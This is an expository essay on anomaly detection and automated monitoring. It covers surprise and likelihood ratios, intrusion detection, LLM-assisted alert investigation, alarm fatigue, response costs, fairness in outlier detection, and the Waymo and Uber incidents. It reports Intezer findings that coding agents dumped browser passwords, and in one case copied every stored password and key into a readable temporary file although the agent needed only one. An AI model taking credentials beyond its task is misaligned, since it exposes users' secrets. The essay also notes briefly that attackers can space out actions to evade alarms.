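Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on the assumptions that made it improbable. It does so when some rival hypothesis makes the event probable and was not too implausible to begin with. The run of fives has such a rival, a die weighted to land on five, but the other sequence does not. If the chance of a weighted die was 1 in 1,000 before the rolls, it is about 60,000 times as likely as a fair die after them.

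The rival explanation must be plausible before the event is observed. Otherwise every sequence of die rolls, even 1642346124, would count as surprising, because one could always imagine a magician who controls the die and loves that sequence.

It is hard to say how plausible the rival explanation has to be. Baras shows that some natural cutoffs contradict each other. If the rival has a prior probability of at least 1% and gives the event a probability of at least 20%, then the event's overall probability is at least 0.2%, so it can't also be rarer than 1 in 1,000. The rival's plausibility therefore has to be judged relative to the event's rarity. By this standard, the copied password file barely qualifies as surprising, since it lowers the probability of normal use only from 99.999% to 99%.

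The main objection to Horwich's account comes from George Schlesinger and from David Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012). Suppose we have examined a die so thoroughly that we are certain it is fair, and it then lands on five ten times in a row. No rival hypothesis is left, so on Horwich's account the surprise should disappear, yet most people would be more astonished than before. Baras replies that we can be astonished without having a reason to look for an explanation. A lottery winner, for example, is astonished but has no reason to suspect anything other than luck. If the die is fair, the ten fives are a coincidence and an investigation would find nothing. This reply seems right for monitoring, because an operator needs to know whether an investigation is likely to find something.

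### The closed-world assumption

The best-known argument in computer security against treating anomalies as attacks is Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning worked well for spam filters and product recommendations but was hardly used in deployed network intrusion detectors. Most operators relied on Snort, a mainly signature-based program.

A spam filter trains on examples of both spam and ordinary mail, so it can learn what separates them. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and treats everything else as hostile. Sommer and Paxson call this the closed-world assumption.

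They accept that the assumption can work if the model of normal behaviour is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. The water tank nearly meets the first condition. Risk-based authentication meets the second, because a false alarm usually delays the user only for a moment.

Network traffic is a much harder case. Its many separate sessions vary enormously in behaviour, and Sommer and Paxson argue that a stable notion of "normal" is difficult to find. They reproduce measurements of traffic on an office network, plotted over intervals ranging from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds. The plots look about equally jagged at every scale, so averaging over longer intervals does not appear to smooth out the bursts.

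The mathematics behind those plots shows why averaging helps so little. If successive intervals were independent, the variance of an average over $m$ of them would shrink in proportion to $1/m$. In traffic of this kind, it shrinks only as

$$\text{variance}\propto m^{-\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

With $\beta=0.4$, for example, averaging over a period 100 times as long reduces the standard deviation by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 10 if the intervals were independent. A surge that lasts for minutes may therefore be ordinary.

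Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between "this is abnormal" and "this is an attack." Whether an anomaly is an attack depends partly on local rules, which a monitor can't learn from any amount of traffic data. For example, one office might ban a file-sharing program that another office uses routinely.

Some of this is out of date, since anomaly detection now protects ordinary logins at large services, as the Telenor and Microsoft examples show. But the semantic gap remains a practical obstacle elsewhere. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that trace links between programs, files and network connections. Research papers report nearly perfect accuracy for such detectors, but an industry survey that Zheng and colleagues cite found that the work of interpreting their output was a key reason companies did not deploy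 them.

### The case for watching anomalies anyway

Defenders of anomaly detection reply that when a threat is unknown, there is nothing better to look for than unusual events. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that fixed rules and signatures "cannot generalize to previously unseen attack patterns". Sommer and Paxson acknowledge the appeal of a method that promises to find new attacks without anyone anticipating their details.

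The likelihood ratio partly supports this reply. Ranking events by rarity amounts to assuming that every event is equally probable in an attack, and a defender who has no idea what an attack would look like may have no better guess. The ranking still depends on how the events are described, as Le Lan and Dinh warn.

Baras's dice example also supports the case for anomaly detection. The sequence 3535353535 seems to need an explanation as much as ten fives in a row, although it is hard to name a plausible mechanism that would produce it. Baras accepts that an observer can reasonably doubt that the rolls happened by chance before thinking of a specific alternative, if there is good reason to expect that one exists. A security analyst may be in the same position when a strange pattern of connections matches no known attack.

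However, defenders usually know something about what attackers want. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw will still usually want passwords, data or a way to return. That is enough for a rough estimate of $P(x\mid T)$, which can be useful even if it is off by a factor of ten. If attackers copy the password file in only 1% of their sessions instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio is still 100, compared with 1 for the odd paper size. Rarity is most useful for choosing which events to examine, and knowing what attackers want can then help to sort them. An attacker with a goal that nobody has considered would still be a problem for both steps.

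### How far recent work has narrowed the gap

Researchers have recently tried to close the semantic gap by using language models to explain a detector's alarms or investigate them.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) tests explanations of detectors that are language models trained on simulated office logs from workers with no recorded misuse. The detectors read each day of a worker's activity as a text and score it by the average surprisal of its words and numbers. "An alert is not evidence of misconduct," Angdembay warns, because a high score can also mean that the worker differs from the people in the training data or that some fields in the log are hard to predict.

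The score depended partly on who the worker was. Each text combined a record of what the worker did with profile fields, such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. Angdembay compared each of 70 insiders' days of misuse with the same person's normal days. The AUROC was 0.684 when every field counted towards the score and 0.851 when only behaviour did, with an improvement for 58 of the 70. The usual test hides much of this problem because it compares days across the whole workforce, and 99.5% of its comparisons in these data were between different people.

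The explanations had further weaknesses. To explain an alert, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse, and present them as what the model has recognised. Angdembay removed five such patterns. The model became slightly worse at predicting behaviour on days of misuse, so it had been using them. But compared with a control edit, the removal did no more damage on those days than on matched normal days. In a separate set of logs, the five patterns were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse that had not been used to select them, and those 14 days came from two people. This evidence is too weak for an analyst to read the patterns as signs of "insider behaviour".

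A fluent language model can produce a description of an attack to fit almost any event. Zheng and colleagues began their work on investigation with the published reports of OCR-APT, an earlier system that passes suspicious activity to a language model and prompts it for an account of the attack. Without information about what was normal on those particular machines, the model described routine maintenance as hostile. It labeled *vmstat*, a standard command that reports memory and processor use, as reconnaissance, and a routine package backup as an attempt to gain higher privileges and stay hidden.

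The ANCHOR system gives the model some of the information it needs to estimate both halves of the likelihood ratio. This includes a baseline of normal activity on the machines under investigation and a list of behaviours that are dangerous in general. ANCHOR also keeps a case file of earlier findings, but adds a new finding only when the model is highly confident that it is suspicious.

The researchers tested ANCHOR on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA exercises. In one recording with 16 known traces of the attack, the language model found seven without the extra information and 14 with all of it. The baseline of normal interactions between programs, files and connections produced the largest single improvement. ANCHOR placed only six of the 16 traces in the correct stage of the attack, up from two without the extra information. It did worse on recordings from Android devices, where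 it found three of 14 traces in one exercise and seven of 18 in another.

ANCHOR's detector, which runs before the language model, scores each interaction by how badly a model of normal activity predicts it. In the recording with 16 traces, the typical score was about 0.08 for reading a file and 6.48 for receiving network data, even when nothing was wrong. A single threshold for all interactions wrongly flagged 124 of 177 harmless time windows. With a separate threshold for each kind of interaction, the detector flagged none of them and still caught all four attack windows. Across all six recordings, however, its precision ranged from 38.5% to 100%.

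ANCHOR is real progress on known kinds of attack in a familiar environment. The tests used inexpensive language models, so stronger ones may do better. But ANCHOR needs clean recordings of normal activity from the same machines, and its list of dangerous behaviours comes from past attacks. An analyst facing a new kind of attack in a new environment would have much less information to work with.

### Alerts set off by AI tools

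The denominator of the likelihood ratio can also change after a rule's author has estimated it. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the security vendor Intezer's August 2026 study of alerts from its customers' systems. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 involved AI. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, caused most of these AI-related alerts, but the total also includes alerts involving chatbots and other AI services.

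Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from an organisation's own AI agent. The attacks that Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait.

Most of the noise came from fixed rules, not from anomaly detectors. Fishbein defines noise as legitimate activity that triggered a detection "written before AI agents existed". One rule reported ransomware when a user installed Anthropic's genuine Claude desktop program, because the installer did things that ransomware also does. At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of the alerts rated "critical" in the study. It flagged a Windows program as a tool for spreading through a network when a coding agent was only setting up its working environment. Novelty did trigger a few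 alerts, such as one for a first sign-in to an OpenAI application.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis by another security vendor, Sophos, also found that coding agents trigger rules meant to catch human attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, in the week of data from June 2026, the agents decrypted browser passwords, listed the contents of Windows' credential store and wrote to the folder of programs that run at startup.

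The study is therefore weak evidence about anomaly detectors, but it shows how a rule can become less useful when ordinary behaviour changes. A rule against copying stored passwords was useful when hardly anyone except intruders copied them. Suppose coding agents raise the probability of such copying in a normal session from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the other figures from the earlier example stay the same, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 10, and the chance of an attack after an alert falls from 1% to 0.01%. An anomaly detector might adapt by learning the new behaviour, but it would raise the same false alarms until then.

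The precision of these alerts depends heavily on what counts as a threat. One coding agent copied every password and key stored on a Mac into a temporary file because it needed one of them. This wasn't an attack, but anyone able to read the file could have taken them all. Intezer classifies such cases as risks, and an operator who counts them as threats would put the precision at nearly 6%, not 0.02%. The study covers only events that raised alerts, so it can't show how many attacks raised none. Intezer, which classified the alerts itself, also sells automated alert handling and so has a commercial interest in finding that most alerts are noise.

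### The Norwegian rocket

Sometimes the information that would explain an anomaly exists but hasn't reached the people watching. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Operators at the Olenegorsk early-warning station in northern Russia saw something that resembled a Trident II, a nuclear missile launched from US Navy submarines. The rocket was much larger and flew higher than Norway's earlier ones.

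According to Chatham House, Norway's foreign ministry sent letters about the launch to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December 1994, five weeks beforehand. The letters gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket should fall, and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. EUCOM, the US military's European Command, says thirty countries were notified. The radar operators did not have this information, and accounts differ on what happened to Russia's letter. In one, the Russian foreign ministry made an error, while an American senator claimed the letter got lost in the mail.

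The letter would have changed the operators' estimate of how likely the signal was without an attack. Suppose they thought that a large rocket would rise from that area on only one peaceful day in 10,000. The letter gave a 27-day window for a launch, so the chance on any day in that window was about 1 in 27. This would have made the same radar signal about 370 times weaker as evidence of an attack. The radar worked correctly, and a more sensitive one would not have shown that the launch had been announced.

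The single rocket looked more threatening to the Russians because they could imagine a nuclear attack that began with one missile. It could explode high in the atmosphere and produce an electromagnetic pulse that blinded their radars before a larger strike. Otherwise, one missile would have seemed an odd way to start a nuclear war, just as five had seemed to Petrov.

Accounts differ on how close the incident came to disaster. Some scholars believe that within minutes, aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. In another version, officials staged the briefcase's activation the next day to show that Russia's forces were ready. According to EUCOM, Russian observers quickly determined that the rocket was not a threat by tracking its path away from Russian airspace.

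## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm affects nobody until something happens as a result. If a detector gives a harmless printout the same score as a break-in, this matters little when the only result is a line in a log, and a great deal when the result is a locked account. The usual responses, from mildest to most forceful, are:

| Response | Example | Cost to a harmless user | What an attacker can still do |
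|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The security officer gets a list of odd logins | None at first | Carry on |
| Ask for confirmation | The service emails a code | A minute or so | Pass the check, for instance by reading the victim's email |
| Delay | A bank holds a transfer until the next day | Lateness | Anything the hold doesn't cover |
| Restrict | The account can open files but not send them | Part of the work | Anything still permitted |
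| Block | The service refuses the login | The whole task | Try another way in |
| Shut down | The plant stops | Everybody's work | Nothing more, though stopping the plant may have been the aim |

In the earlier example of a company's login sessions, copying the password file and printing on an odd paper size were equally rare. If the monitor only logs them, the person at the printer gets a printout and never hears about the alarm. If it blocks them, the company has in effect banned the odd paper size, although nobody chose to ban it and using it is no evidence of an attack. The baseline, score and threshold are the same whether the monitor logs or blocks, so the response determines whether the monitor penalizes an action just for being unexpected.

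### When blocking pays

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is a threat, given everything the monitor knows about it. Let $C$ be the cost of blocking a harmless action and $L$ the loss from letting a threat through. Blocking costs $(1-p)C$ on average, because the cost arises only if the action was harmless. Letting the action through costs $pL$ on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

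$$pL>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

With $C=100$ and $L=1{,}000{,}000$, the limit is 100/1,000,100, or about 0.0001. At that limit, the monitor blocks roughly 10,000 harmless actions for each threat it stops. It breaks even because 10,000 blocks at 100 each total 1,000,000, which equals $L$.

The rule uses the probability of a threat, not the anomaly score. In the company example above, copying the password file raised the chance of an attack to about 1%, a hundred times the limit, so the monitor should block it. Printing on odd paper left the chance at 0.001%, a tenth of the limit, so blocking it would cost 100 to prevent an expected loss of only 10. A monitor that blocks on rarity alone would stop both actions and lose about 90 on every odd printout. In this example, an action has to be at least ten times as likely in an attack as in normal use to justify a block.

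A larger loss does not justify blocking actions just because they are rare. If $L$ rises above 10 million, the limit falls below one in 100,000, and blocking the odd paper size becomes worthwhile, but so does blocking every other session of average risk, however routine. If the only reason to block surprising actions is an enormous loss, with no evidence that they are more likely to be threats, the same reason supports closing the system to everyone.

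Where that evidence exists, there is a good case for accepting thousands of wrongful blocks. A blocked user can phone the help desk or finish the job tomorrow, but the owner of a wrecked turbine or a leaked medical database cannot undo the damage. Wrongful blocks inconvenience many people slightly, and the organisation can compensate them. A single catastrophic loss might end the organisation, so it is reasonable to give that loss more weight than its monetary value. Blocking can also be the right decision when the estimates are wrong. With a 1% chance of an attack, blocking the copied password file is still worthwhile if the true loss is only a fiftieth of what the defender assumed.

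### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 100 probably stands for a user's lost time. But some unexpected actions are beneficial, such as the first use of a better tool or an improvised repair that keeps a machine running. The benefit may come months later, to people other than the one who was blocked, and people don't report improvements that never happened. Suppose one blocked action in a thousand would have led to something worth 500,000. That adds 500 to the average loss from a wrongful block, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Blocking also leaves no evidence that the action was harmless, which distorts the data for later baselines.

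The stop may itself be dangerous. If a stop causes an accident with probability $q$, at a loss of $L_s$, the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{C+qL_s}{C+qL_s+L}$$

If $q$ is 1 in 1,000 and $L_s$ is 1,000,000, the average loss from a wrongful stop rises from 100 to 1,100. The monitor then breaks even at about 900 wrongful stops per threat, down from 10,000.

Both corrections still rely on the assumption that the harm from each stop is independent of the other stops. One car stopped in a traffic lane is a nuisance, but a few hundred stopped on the same evening can delay a fire engine. One unusual event can set off every monitor in a city at once, so a designer can't dismiss mass stoppages as too unlikely to plan for.

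### What the Waymo cars were waiting for

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses. The stalled cars were waiting for remote staff to answer these requests. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion. At a later city hearing, covered by The Voice of San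 Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had managed the early stages well and that the difficulty came as the outage lasted into the evening.

A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. Few cars wait long when eight requests arrive each minute, but when twelve arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits twelve minutes for an answer.

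City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. There was about one long stop for every four or five signals crossed, though Waymo describes the checks as occasional. The comparison is rough, because some cars may have been stuck behind other traffic and the counts of stops and signals may cover different hours.

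The stops also created risks. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The event that stranded the cars therefore also tied up people who could have helped clear them. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

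Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each car on its own, since its designers intended it to stop and request help, but the fleet as a whole had a weakness. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

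Asking for confirmation is near the mild end of the table above, and for a login it usually belongs there. But a taxi that stops in a traffic lane to wait for confirmation holds up itself and everyone behind it. How disruptive a response is therefore depends on what the system does while it waits, and for how long.

Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. A dark signal is normally rare but expected in a blackout, so a car with this information has much less reason to request a check.

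Cars that stop less often can also fail to stop when they should. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had already banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents. In one, a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). These failures may be unrelated to the changes after the blackout, but they show why Waymo could not program its cars to keep going whenever something looked odd.

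### The second of delay in the Uber crash

In 2018, when the software in Uber's test cars detected an emergency, it waited before braking in case the alarm was false.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

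At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. It defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency it began "action suppression". It held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began.

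When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the speed would have fallen only to the low or middle 30s. Removing the delay alone would probably have made a modest difference.

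The NTSB accepted that brief action suppression may be technically reasonable, because developers expect false alarms in an experimental system. It objected to combining suppression with a design that would not brake merely to soften a crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference and, five months before the crash, had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB's summary gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later phased out action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

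Both companies' designs had the car wait for a person. The Waymo car waited while stopped, which endangered people who needed the road, and the Uber car waited while traveling at more than 40 mph, so waiting was risky in both cases. Both designs also assumed that the person would respond in time, but the NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails.

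### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Operators become inattentive when a system rarely fails. They also learn to ignore a system that raises many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when 25% of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly 25% of them. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

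Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. Matching also misses three quarters of the real threats. For safety, the effective detection rate is the detector's rate multiplied by the operator's response rate. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that caught every intrusion but raised 100 false alarms a day had a precision of 2%. An operator who responded to 2% of its alarms at random would act on only 2% of the intrusions it caught.

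People may not follow the pattern that far down. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants, using a simulated chemical plant. Their alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. They varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how common the faults were.

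In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the alarms. Their average response rates again looked like matching, at least when half the alarms or fewer were true. These averages alone are weak evidence that individuals match, because the students used different strategies. Of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly all. Even those who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than matching would predict.

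In the second experiment, 80 different students could check an alarm against the plant's data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the correct decision on 98%. Checking slowed their work on a second task. In the three conditions with the least reliable alarms, they completed about 19% fewer orders in that task than the students who could not check. In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alarms. But the benefit depended on workload, which the fourth experiment increased by adding another task.

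Checks in the workplace take longer. Erbacher's staffing calculation uses five minutes per alarm, and at that rate the 100 daily false alarms in Axelsson's installation would fill a working day. The students also lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a false response, whereas a missed intrusion can do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of which monitored other organisations for a fee. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the alarms were false but said the team still had to look at them.

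The figure is one person's estimate from a small sample that the researchers did not choose at random. The interviews also suggest that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected a pattern that had a legitimate explanation. One tool accurately reported outdated versions of Java on the networks of companies that already knew they had many. Another raised an alarm whenever a customer sold a product called a "drop table", because the same words are a database command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts could not turn that rule off, since it might also catch a real attack.

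Benign triggers are still false alarms in the sense used here, but a more accurate sensor would not remove them. Analysts need to know what is happening in the organisation, and often nobody tells them. In one centre, a flood of unfamiliar network traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that neither the analysts nor the networking team sitting next to them knew about.

False alarms also affect which responses an organisation will automate. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Most centres also avoid automatic action, because a mistaken block could interrupt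 the business.

More recent evidence suggests that analysts judge alarms better than they can explain them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own systems. They correctly decided whether there was a real security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is tiny, and 83% would be unimpressive if nearly all the alarms were false. Still, the missing justifications matter when the system responds to an alarm by blocking someone. A person who can't learn why they were blocked has little to appeal against, and colleagues can't turn an unexplained judgement into a better rule.

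### Graded responses and waiting for more evidence

The blocking rule compared only two options, letting the action through and blocking it. Adding a third, phoning the user, can remove most of the wrongful blocks. Suppose a call costs 20, and every honest user passes the check but so does one intruder in twenty. At the old limit of 1 in 10,000, letting the action through and blocking it each cost about 100 on average. Calling costs 25 on average, made up of 20 for the call and 5 for the intruders who get past.

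With the same values of $C$ and $L$ as before, the cheapest response depends on the chance of a threat:

| Chance that the action is a threat | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 47,500 | Let it through |
| Between about 1 in 47,500 and 1 in 630 | Call the user |
| Above about 1 in 630 | Block |

The person printing on an odd paper size gets their printout, and the monitor still blocks the copied password file. With the new blocking threshold, it stops about 630 harmless actions per threat instead of 10,000.

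This advantage depends on prompt answers. If calls back up, as Waymo's requests did, each one costs the user more. Once a call costs about 95, calling is no longer the cheapest option at any level of risk. A designer therefore has to plan the staffing, or the fallback for unanswered calls, around days when many alarms arrive together.

The monitor can also wait to see whether more alarms follow. Suppose an intruder sets off an alarm in half of all minutes, and an ordinary user in one minute out of 200. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, and each minute without an alarm roughly halves them. If one session in 100,000 is an attack, the chance of an attack is 0.1% after one alarm, 9% after alarms in two consecutive minutes, and 91% after three.

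The simple "m-strike" policy acts after a fixed number of alarms. If it only counts alarms, it penalises people for long sessions, since an ordinary user in this example triggers three alarms in ten hours on average. A Bayes policy updates the probability of an attack and acts when that probability passes a limit, so it can also take into account the minutes without an alarm.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* responds to the base-rate problem by proposing a third kind, the waiting-time policy, which specifies how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. The paper derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Because that solution is hard to use in many settings, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did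 better than Bayes and m-strike policies. However, real intruders may behave differently from simulated ones, and someone who knows the policy could spread their actions out to avoid a second alarm.

Whether the monitor should wait for more alarms before blocking depends on how fast the damage accumulates. In the example, an intruder needs four minutes on average to set off two more alarms. At 10,000 of damage a minute, a real intruder would do 40,000 of damage during the wait. The chance that the threat is real after one alarm is 0.1%, so the expected damage from waiting is 40, compared with a cost of about 100 for blocking at once. Waiting is better, provided that few honest users set off the later alarms. But if the intruder can do the full 1,000,000 of damage in the first minute, the expected damage from waiting is 1,000, and the monitor should block immediately.

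A temporary restriction can make the wait less risky. The monitor might hold outgoing transfers for those four minutes but let the user do everything else. If nine tenths of the damage would come from transfers, the expected damage during the wait falls from 40 to 4. An honest user's transfer would be a few minutes late. A car can similarly brake gently while it checks whether a hazard is real, although a driver close behind may have to brake too.

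## How monitoring changes what counts as normal

When a monitor blocks an action, that action never appears in the records of completed work, so a baseline built from those records will make the action look even rarer than before. The baseline can also be skewed before the first alarm, because it reflects whoever was using the system during the monitor's training period.

### Rare people and rare activities

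A monthly maintenance job, a new employee or the only Linux user in an office supplies few examples of normal behaviour. The baseline describes such cases badly, so they tend to score as anomalous even when they are harmless. If the rare users belong to a minority group, the monitor can subject members of that group to extra scrutiny.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, measured this effect and tried to correct it. They started with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each record, and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Training minimises the total error over all records. A small group adds little to that total, so the total can stay low even if the network reconstructs the group's members poorly.

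They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones. In the real datasets, the detector's targets were high earners in US census records, late payers among Taiwanese credit card customers, abusive tweets, and advertisements among images on web pages. The smaller groups in the first three were women, customers aged 25 or under, and tweets in African-American dialect. The advertisement dataset had no such group, so the researchers assigned one at random. In each real dataset the larger group outnumbered the smaller by four to one, and about 5% of each group were true targets, so an accurate detector would flag both groups at about the same rate. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two flag rates, where 1 means equal rates.

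| Dataset | Original: larger group | Original: smaller group | FairOD: larger group | FairOD: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 2.6% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Synthetic 2 | 3.6% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Census | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Credit | 4.5% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Tweets | 3.7% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The original detector flagged tweets in African-American dialect nearly three times as often as other tweets, although abuse was equally common in both groups. It was also bad at finding abuse, with an AUROC of about 0.57 for the larger group and 0.55 for the smaller.

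FairOD adds two penalties during training. One discourages correlation between the score and group membership. The other discourages departures from the original detector's ranking within each group, because otherwise the network could equalise the flag rates by flagging members of one group at random. FairOD needs data on group membership only during training, not when it scores people.

The correction reduced accuracy only slightly, with AUROC never falling by more than 0.005 for either group on any dataset. Average precision fell more in some cases. In the first synthetic dataset, it dropped from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger group, though it rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the smaller one. The correction barely worked on the credit data, where the ratio of the groups' flag rates moved only from 0.70 to 0.71, although the paper's main text describes the rates as nearly equal across the datasets.

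Equal flag rates are also the wrong target if threats are more common in one group. Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B are threats, and a detector flags 5% of each group and catches every threat. It wrongly flags 3.1% of the harmless people in A and 4.0% of those in B. Shekhar and colleagues had equal threat rates by construction, but an operator without labelled threats doesn't know whether threats are equally common in each group.

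Some detectors flag small groups too often, while others are biased the opposite way. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same share of outliers, then deleted members of one group at random. An autoencoder flagged the shrunken group too often, as did an isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. The local outlier factor had the opposite bias. It compares how isolated a record is with how isolated its neighbours are, so once the group's ordinary members were sparse too, its outliers stood out less and false alarms shifted to the larger group. FairOD handled the difference in size well, but it raised more false alarms about a group that had broken into many small subgroups.

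*Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) offers another correction. It adapted the local outlier factor and reported large gains in fairness, sometimes with a marginal loss of quality. But *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) found that most fairness-aware methods still tend to mislabel normal members of a much smaller group. Group size alone doesn't predict the direction of the bias or whether a correction will work, so operators have to measure flag rates on the system they use.

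### A baseline that moves

Behaviour changes, so a fixed baseline goes out of date. NIDES, an early intrusion detector from SRI, adaptively learned what was normal for each user, group and remote computer. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that network traffic varies with the time of day and that a computer's behaviour depends on the programs running on it, so most detectors need regular updates. A simple way to update is a moving average:

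$$m_t=m_{t-1}+a(x_t-m_{t-1})$$

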